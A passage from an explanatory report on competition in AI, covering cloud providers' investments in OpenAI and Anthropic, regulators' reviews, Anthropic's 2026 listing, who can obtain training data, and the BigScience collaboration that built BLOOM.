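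Cloud providers invest in AI developers that then spend money on the providers' own services, which FTC staff called "circular spending" in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report that drew on the companies' contracts and internal documents. Publicly reported figures show that these spending commitments could match or exceed the investment. Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud after Amazon's first $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google, which had agreed to invest $2.55 billion.

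Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of a developer, and the developer agrees to buy $8 billion of computing from it over four years. Supplying this computing costs the cloud company $5 billion. Its net outlay is

$10 billion − $8 billion + $5 billion = $7 billion

The cloud company earned $3 billion on the computing, so its $10 billion stake cost it $7 billion. If the developer then fails, the cloud company loses $7 billion instead of $10 billion. If the developer triples in value without issuing more shares, the stake is worth $30 billion.

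The cloud company gets this discount only if it would otherwise have had spare capacity. When computing is scarce, it could have sold the same machine time to another customer and earned the $3 billion anyway, so the stake costs it the full $10 billion. The deal still protects the company against a fall in demand. One company noted in internal documents that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally, and would at least recover what it had spent on the machines.

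The cloud company's accounts can make such a deal look better than it is. The $10 billion it invests appears as an asset rather than a cost, and the $8 billion the developer spends on its computing appears as revenue, even if the developer hasn't yet sold anything. How much this matters depends on the developer's other income. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from its customers could have paid for the computing without the investment. If the developer earns almost nothing, the cloud company's sales to it will last only as long as investors keep funding it.

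At least one cloud company said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately, but documents that FTC staff read suggest several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the large cloud commitment.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. It built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which Microsoft ranked in 2020 among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers. By October 2024 it had invested $13.75 billion. In return it received a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to build OpenAI's models into its own products.

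The two companies rewrote these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27 per cent at about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for all of OpenAI. The stake had been 32.5 per cent before OpenAI's latest funding rounds. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which is about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by October 2024. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

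Some of Microsoft's rights were to end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel to verify any such claim. In April 2026 the companies dropped the condition and most of the remaining exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) describes the newer terms, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* give the 20 per cent rates.

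| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where developers can buy access to OpenAI's models | Only Azure, until AGI | Any cloud, but products launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | 20% until 2030, up to a total cap |
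| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models | None |

OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud prompted the change, according to The Decoder. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for payments that no longer depend on whether OpenAI builds AGI. It receives them even when OpenAI makes the sale on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

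The Irish Times still put Microsoft's stake at $135 billion in April 2026, although investors by then valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A 27 per cent stake would be worth about $230 billion at that valuation, but the new shares OpenAI issued have probably reduced Microsoft's percentage.

OpenAI now pays Microsoft more in a year than Microsoft invested in OpenAI during the first five years of its investment. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports from the company's accounts that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on this revenue. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that year, about three months of average payments, which could simply reflect normal billing.

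Large firms also depend on the laboratories they finance. An analysis of Microsoft's filings, described in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026), found that OpenAI accounts for about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft as a whole is much less exposed. Azure alone brings in more than $100 billion a year, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

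### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies almost from the start. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and doubled that in 2024. By October 2026 it had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google had invested roughly $3 billion by late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, and has invested more since.

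After the November 2026 listing, Amazon holds 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the offer price of $83 a share, these non-voting stakes are worth about $160 billion and $148 billion.

Published figures for Amazon's stake in Anthropic vary widely because they count different shares. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of the stock that exists after the listing. It would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes, but a cap on its ownership prevents this, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. Before the listing, Bloomberg calculated a stake of about 9 per cent, also counting shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. The 23.8 per cent figure best describes how much Amazon could gain if Anthropic does well, but Amazon has none of the votes.

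Rises in Anthropic's value have produced large paper profits for its investors. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The same rises caused most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026, because notes that convert into shares become a larger liability as the shares become more valuable. The resulting charge did not involve any cash payment.

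Anthropic must pay cash for the computing it has promised to buy. According to Hindustan Times, it owes at least $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Microsoft also owns Anthropic shares, and gained $3.2 billion on them in the quarter to June 2026. The three minimums total $269.4 billion, about 30 per cent of the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases of all kinds. At the end of 2025 its non-cancellable computing commitments were only $54.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

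The cloud companies also sell access to Anthropic's Claude models. Customers can buy it through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025.

The rate may have risen since then. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so cloud sales were about $7.8 billion. Fees to all sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of this went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of those sales. Other partners probably received some of it, so 35 cents is best treated as an upper estimate.

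### The chip makers and the stock market

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, below their opening price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

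Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the offer price. They included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft. Nvidia's purchase extends the cloud-for-equity arrangement to a chip supplier. Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceXAI, so some of Nvidia's investment could return to it as sales. A chip maker gains even when the developer rents from a cloud company, because the cloud company has to buy the chips.

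Even so, suppliers and other technology companies provided only about a quarter of the $107.3 billion raised in the two sales. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, and Amazon's $18 billion is about an eighth of that. Most of Anthropic's capital now seems to come from investors who don't sell it computing, although Google's total contribution is unclear.

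Existing shareholders sold some of the shares in the public offering, so Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. With the $26 billion and about $132 billion that it already had in cash and short-term investments, it has around $237 billion. That is more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, but only about a quarter of its $895.4 billion in total commitments. Anthropic will have to pay the rest out of sales or raise more money.

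So far, Anthropic's customers have paid most of its bills. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. The money it pays cloud companies therefore no longer comes mainly from their own investment in it. But Anthropic has little room for error. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

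### What the competition authorities found

The FTC can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power on Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, and a year later its staff published a report on the companies' partnerships. The report withholds many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a contract term belongs to.

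Cloud companies that invested in AI developers received rights that a purely financial investor would rarely have. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw its partner's revenue trends every week. Another planned to use its partner's model outputs to train its own models. Some partners also exchanged engineers, which one company described as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. The developers received discounted computing, technical support and influence over the design of new chips.

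FTC staff identified three possible harms. The cloud companies might favour their partners over other developers when allocating computing. The partners might find it too expensive to leave because of their contracts or because their software was adapted to one company's chips. The information the cloud companies received might also help them compete with the developers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said in its announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The staff report is more cautious and says that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him.

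The documents predate October 2024, and some terms have since changed. Microsoft, for example, has lost most of the exclusivity the report describes. The report is therefore better evidence of what cloud companies could demand from a young developer then than of what they can demand now.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The CMA could investigate only if Microsoft had gained a new level of control. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that British law recognises three levels: material influence, de facto control (control in practice without legal ownership) and legal control. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that the partnership did not qualify, because Microsoft had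 had material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to de facto control.

Early influence made a later review harder, because an investor that acquires material influence with its first billion dollars can invest many billions more and greatly deepen the partnership without changing its legal level of control. The CMA warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. It also opened reviews of four similar partnerships, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, according to the law firm Weil.

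### Do the deals entrench the largest companies?

Those who think so can point out that Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic's success in at least three ways, since they own shares in it, rent computing to it and take a fee when they sell its models. Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that these companies can see Anthropic's prices and could favour their own models.

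A firm that owns part of a competitor also has less reason to compete with it. Suppose a business moves a $100 contract from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, which it buys through Google's cloud, and either developer would make $40 of profit on the contract, after Google's fee in Anthropic's case. Google loses its $40 but receives about $16 in fees, at the 2025 rate, and its 13.7 per cent share of Anthropic's profit is worth about $5.50. Its net loss is about $18.50, and its profit from renting chips to Anthropic reduces that further.

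This calculation shows only that an incentive exists. Google also has good reasons to want customers for Gemini, including the data and long-term relationships they bring. The steep fall in prices reported by the OECD suggests that competition between models has remained intense despite the cross-ownership. There would be more reason to worry if the developers' prices stopped falling while the investors' stakes kept their value.

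The opposing argument is that the cloud companies' money helped create competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not have bought enough computing without these deals, and their models now compete directly with those of their investors. Google, for example, has helped finance Anthropic, one of the most serious competitors to its own AI laboratory. A company intent only on protecting its position could have kept its chips for itself.

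The developers have also gained bargaining power as they have grown. OpenAI started with a single cloud provider, which had exclusive rights, but can now sell through any provider. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider but has promised more money to Google. It has also signed contracts with SpaceXAI, Broadcom and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic no longer depends on any one supplier to survive, though its suppliers are somewhat less varied than they appear, because Broadcom supplies Google-designed chips and SpaceXAI sells a competing model.

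Anthropic's stock market listing gives it another source of money without giving the cloud companies control. One share, held by a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Amazon and Google could still pressure Anthropic as suppliers, but they would risk losing one of their largest customers and damaging their own investments.

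The evidence favours the view that the deals made the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, strong competitors. Their investors have exchanged much of their early control for payments and shares, and both developers are now too valuable as customers to pressure easily. But this doesn't help developers that never had such a deal. Demand from the two companies has probably already raised the price of renting chips, and Anthropic's commitments alone reserve years of future capacity. A start-up now has to find chips that the leading developers haven't already ordered, often from cloud companies that own part of those developers.

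## Who can get training data

Unlike the full capacity of a chip, the same text can be used by two developers at once, because copying an archive costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Training data therefore becomes concentrated only where some developers can get text that others can't, and the extent of this varies a good deal between the five main sources.

| Source | Can an outsider get it? |
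|---|---|
| Web crawls | Yes, free of charge, except for pages behind logins and sites that block crawlers |
| Books | Old ones are free; newer ones have to be bought and scanned |
| Licensed archives, such as news and forums | Only by paying, if the owner agrees to sell |
| Users' conversations with a chatbot | Mostly not, apart from small public collections |
| Text that other models generate | Yes, though the model's terms may forbid it |

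Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived the web since 2008 and gives its collection away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the collection at more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, and says it grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) reports that recent models with public documentation trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Much of the raw crawl is duplicated or useless, so builders of public data sets such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb compete on how well they filter it. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that filtering cannot recover pages Common Crawl never fetched.

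### The 2024 audit of website restrictions

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, by name, not to visit certain pages. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, Common Crawl's crawler is CCBot and Google's search crawler is Googlebot. Crawlers can ignore the file.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit by the research collective the Data Provenance Initiative, used monthly copies of websites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The audit covered the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three public data sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma (about 3,950 domains after overlaps), plus 10,000 domains drawn at random from those that appear in all three. It counted a token as restricted if the token's domain barred at least one of seven organisations' crawlers from the whole site: Google,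 OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

The restricted share of tokens in the three data sets rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to 5–7 per cent by April 2024. In C4 the share was about 5 per cent overall and 28 per cent among the largest and best-maintained sources. The change was greatest for news sites, where the restricted share of tokens among the largest domains rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent in a year. Terms of service restricted about 45 per cent of C4, though this estimate has a margin of error of some 15 percentage points. Most crawlers do not read such terms.

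The headline figure is larger than the loss to any one developer, because it counts all of a site's restricted tokens even if the site blocked only OpenAI. C4's largest domains blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 per cent of tokens, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3 per cent each, and Google's search crawler from 1 per cent. Anyone who relied on Common Crawl therefore lost about half the headline figure. The loss was also mainly of new text. C4 dates from April 2019, and a block that a newspaper added in 2024 does not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

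### What has happened since

The newest large measurement found much lower opt-out rates. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70 per cent (Germany) and 3.82 per cent (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. This doesn't mean that the restrictions have gone away, because Lawenda counted sites, most of them small, while the 2024 audit's headline figure counted tokens, which come disproportionately from large sites. When the 2024 audit counted domains in its random sample, it found restrictive files on only 3.4 per cent of them.

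Lawenda's lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. A random sample from the official Slovak register showed that such lists miss about a third of opt-outs. Default settings of web platforms and hosting companies, rather than decisions by site owners, produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs, so one company could open or close thousands of sites at once by changing its policy.

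Large news sites are much more likely than the average site to block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly 75 per cent of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Lawenda cites a comparison in which 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys these files may therefore get a worse selection of news, even if the total amount barely shrinks.

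Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much worse a model performs when its training data leaves out websites that bar AI crawlers. They took FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of web pages, and removed every document whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the tokens by 8 per cent. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full set and one on the reduced set. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first scored 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8, effectively the same. A model trained without a further 1,158 news publishers scored 42.6.

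One reason is that other sites republish articles. The share of documents containing a long verbatim passage from the New York Times website fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent after the filtering. Medicine was an exception, where models did worse without the major publishers' data.

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment tested a different mixture of data rather than a smaller supply. The loss formula given earlier suggests that if the exponent b were 0.3, losing 8 per cent of the tokens would raise the error from limited data by about 2.5 per cent. That is a modest disadvantage, and larger developers that obey the files have it too.

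### Blocks that favour Google and careless crawlers

Website owners have more reason to let Google crawl their sites than to let its competitors do so, because Google sends them far more readers in return. In mid-2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, measured how many pages each company's crawler fetched for every visitor the company sent to a site. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports the figures as about 14 for Google's search crawler, 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's.

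Google offers a separate opt-out for AI, called Google-Extended. But Digiday reports that sites using it can still appear in AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results, because these depend on the search crawler. Most publishers have not dared to block that crawler. This gives Google an advantage in answering questions with fresh material, though it isn't evidence that Google trains its models on pages whose owners have opted out.

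Longpre and colleagues note that some sites block Common Crawl to stop AI companies from downloading their text second-hand, which also shuts out academics. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found 12 rules barring Common Crawl's crawler for each rule admitting it, compared with 5 to 1 for OpenAI's GPTBot. These ratios don't show how many sites block either crawler, but they suggest that owners who make exceptions make them more often for OpenAI than for Common Crawl.

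Crawlers can ignore any of these rules. As *terms.txt* (2026) recounts, Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred its crawler. The EU's AI Act does oblige providers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Cloudflare can also block crawlers at the network level, and since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether they want this. Studies of robots.txt do not detect such blocks, so they understate how much of the web is closed to crawlers.

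### What licences and lawsuits cost

A developer that cannot crawl an archive may be able to buy access. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. That May, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the newspaper, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. According to PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers*, Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 over access it hadn't sold, alleging that the company had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after claiming to have stopped.

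A fixed fee for data, like the cost of training, is higher per sale for a small developer because it is spread over fewer sales. Of the two hypothetical developers from earlier, one sells a thousand trillion tokens at a full cost of $2.50 per million, and the other sells a tenth as much at $7. If each pays $250 million for the same archives, the fee adds 25 cents per million tokens for the larger firm and $2.50 for the smaller one, so the gap between their costs grows from $4.50 to $6.75. The smaller firm can avoid the fee by doing without the archives, but its model may be worse.

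Data owners can charge different buyers different prices. Another copy costs them almost nothing, so they would gain by selling to a start-up for whatever it could afford, provided this didn't weaken their position with larger customers. A fee that rose with the buyer's revenue would remove most of start-ups' disadvantage. But negotiating a contract has fixed costs, and an owner may not think a small contract is worth the lawyers' time.

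In the largest known payment for training data so far, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its downloading of pirated copies of their books. A federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors*. The settlement covers more than 482,000 works and pays about $3,000 for each, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

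Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion to settle a piracy claim, not to license the books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that an earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that AI companies may train on books they buy legally. Assuming it cost $30 to buy and scan each book, 482,000 books would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement. A well-funded start-up could pay that, but it would be relying on one district judge's reading of American law.

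Large firms can also bear legal risk more easily. Anthropic's settlement over books equals about eight days of its revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A university laboratory that had used only 10,000 of the same books would owe $30 million at the same price of $3,000 per book, which few laboratories could survive.

### Training on openly licensed text

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by collecting only text that anyone may reuse. The two largest efforts are Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, and the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled from 30 sources (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025).

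| | Common Pile | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.6 terabytes, or 1.8 after filtering | About 2 trillion tokens |
| Language | Mainly English | Multilingual, with at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages |
| Typical contents | Code, patents, research papers, public records | Old books and newspapers, government records, research papers, code |
| Largest model its builders trained | 7 billion parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |

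The Common Pile and Common Corpus both accept text in the public domain and text under licences that allow anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. By contrast, ROOTS, the earlier multilingual data set used to train the BLOOM model, includes web text without open licences. The Common Pile also excludes text generated by language models, because the law is unsettled on whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce freely licensed text.

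Checking licences is laborious because people often repost copyrighted work under licences they had no right to grant. For web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, since a notice may apply only to a photograph on the page. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, because its licence information was unreliable. Langlais and colleagues used OpenAlex for most of their scientific collection, so some of Common Corpus may be less open than labelled.

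To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained two versions of a model called Comma and compared them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. The table gives percentage scores. The average covers eleven tests, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
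|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

With equal amounts of training, models trained on openly licensed data perform about as well on average as those trained on unlicensed data. They are strong on code and academic knowledge but weak on everyday common sense, probably because people rarely put open licences on personal blogs and on writing about hobbies or sport. However, the models they match date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs far better, but its training took about 40 times as much compute as Comma 1T's, as estimated by a rule of thumb, so its lead doesn't come from unlicensed data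 alone.

A smaller experiment by Kandpal and colleagues better isolates the quality of the text. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different data set. Training on FineWeb, which is unlicensed web text, gave an average test score of 43.7 per cent, compared with 40.8 for the filtered Common Pile and 37.6 for Common Corpus. The tests were in English, which put the multilingual Common Corpus at a disadvantage.

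Quantity is the harder limit. The filtered Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, at the roughly four bytes per token that Kandpal and colleagues use. To reach a trillion tokens, Comma 1T was trained on many sources six times. Comma 2T was trained on some up to 16 times, which Kandpal and colleagues expect brings diminishing returns. Common Corpus is larger, but Langlais and colleagues say it is enough only for small models. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model almost equals Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test (0.797 against 0.799). On two reasoning tests with two answer choices per question, where guessing gives 0.5, it scores 0.526 and 0.541, compared with 0.594 and 0.593 for Gemma.

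Open collections could grow considerably. About half of the Common Pile's text dates from 2020 or later, and Common Corpus shares less than 2 per cent of its pages with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, so it mostly adds text that web-based data sets lack. For now, an outsider who insists on open licences can build a respectable small model but cannot gather enough text to train a frontier one.

### Is data becoming concentrated?

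Researchers can calculate a rough concentration index for chips, starting from suppliers' sales, but they can't do the same for training data because closed developers publish no inventory of their text. The restriction studies record what website owners ask for rather than what developers hold, and their percentages differ greatly depending on whether they count sites, tokens or publishers. The licence prices come mostly from press reports. Training data also has no natural unit, since a token from a medical journal may be worth far more than one from a shopping site.

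There is little evidence that a few firms are gaining exclusive control of ordinary text. Common Crawl still adds billions of pages a month, and obeying every opt-out in early 2025 barely lowered a small model's scores on general tests.

Developers without access to closed archives can also use synthetic text. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A trillion tokens of such answers would cost $2.5 million at $2.50 per million tokens, the larger firm's full cost in the earlier example. That is far less than the price of a year's access to Reddit's posts. The leading companies' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models this way, but such rules are hard to enforce. A model trained mainly on another's answers is also more likely to catch up with that model than to surpass it.

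Developers can avoid those terms by generating the text themselves, but this takes chips. Producing a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter for each token, which is more than three times the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on those tokens. Generating text therefore favours the firms that already have the most chips.

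The case for concentration is stronger for specialised archives and users' conversations. Developers with enough money can buy the archives, but conversations come from having a popular product. WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations with ChatGPT, shows why conversations are useful. In a sample that Longpre and colleagues examined, more than 30 per cent of conversations involved creative writing and fewer than 1 per cent concerned the news, whereas news sites supplied nearly 40 per cent of the tokens from C4's largest web domains. WildChat's users came through a technical website and may not be typical, but web pages are still a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. A company with a popular chatbot can learn this from its own records every day, while a new developer has to attract users first.

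## BigScience and the BLOOM language model

BigScience, a research collaboration that ran from early 2021 to mid-2022, was the biggest attempt to train a large model without owning chips or having investors or licensed archives. It relied on a supercomputer lent by a government and on many unpaid contributors. BLOOM, the language model it produced, has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and anyone can download it.

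Volunteers had already built language models on a smaller scale. EleutherAI, a collective formed online in 2020, published a well-documented set of mostly English text called the Pile and trained a series of models on it. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 20 billion parameters. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe EleutherAI as the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

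### The grant on Jean Zay

The project grew out of conversations between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the start-up Hugging Face, and two people in French public computing, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Requena was at GENCI, which provides France's national supercomputers, and Lavallée was at IDRIS, which runs one of them, Jean Zay, for the national research organisation CNRS. Jean Zay then had nearly 2,700 graphics chips (GPUs). Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, recount that the three soon settled on training a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models privately, and neither outside researchers nor the people the models were most likely to harm had any say.

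In February 2021, Hugging Face staff and French academic and industry researchers applied for five million hours of computing. GENCI awarded the grant, which Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* valued at about €3 million. OpenAI reportedly spent that much on cloud computing roughly every two hours in 2025.

Accounts differ on what kind of hours these were. BigScience's own history gives no unit. BigDATAwire (2022) wrote of five million CPU-hours, meaning time on ordinary processors, while CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* described the five million hours as the time it took to train BLOOM. But Le Scao and colleagues report that the final training run used 1,082,990 compute hours, and 384 GPUs running for 117 days add up to

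384 × 117 × 24 ≈ 1.08 million hours

The project therefore counted one GPU running for one hour as a compute hour, and the whole grant was almost certainly five million GPU-hours. Le Scao and colleagues also estimate that the final run produced 37 per cent of the emissions from all the project's computing. If emissions were proportional to hours, the whole project used about 2.9 million GPU-hours, which fits within the grant.

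### Thirty working groups

When more than 200 people had joined, the organisers decided to run BigScience as a year-long research workshop, which opened in May 2021. Participants could start new working groups, so the number grew from 10 to 30. Some groups collected data, compared model designs or ran the training, while others worked on evaluation, privacy, law and ethics. A few pursued their own interests, such as biomedical or historical texts, and contributed little to BLOOM.

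Each group had chairs, who met every two weeks. The groups decided by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone affected or with relevant expertise before moving on. They also wrote an ethical charter that committed the project to inclusion, openness and responsibility. Few people took part in the charter's early discussions, so the organisers used a questionnaire to adopt the final version.

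More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but many did little or nothing. Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 people who contributed to the project's published work. Le Scao and colleagues name 35 major contributors, who were indispensable or gave the project more than a fifth of their time.

The project's two main papers report participants from 38 countries, while Hugging Face claimed more than 70 in its launch post. The lower number is better documented, since it is based on where 308 people with traceable contributions lived. Hugging Face doesn't explain its figure, which may include everyone who registered.

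### The ROOTS corpus

BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants chose and documented the sources for 62 per cent of it. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, an existing data set that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl.

The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and expanded the list on the advice of language communities. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose sources and guide the filtering. Volunteers at hackathons catalogued 252 sources. They and other participants also proposed websites, and the project retrieved these sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling the sites again. It obtained usable text from 539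 domains.

BigScience filtered its data to keep text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar. A program measured features such as repeated phrases and the proportion of common function words, and fluent speakers chose the cut-off values for each language. This took far more labour than applying one automatic filter to everything. Le Scao and colleagues argue that the work was worthwhile because automatic filters can do unnoticed damage. For example, a list of banned words meant to remove pornography from another data set had also removed text by gay people and text in African American English.

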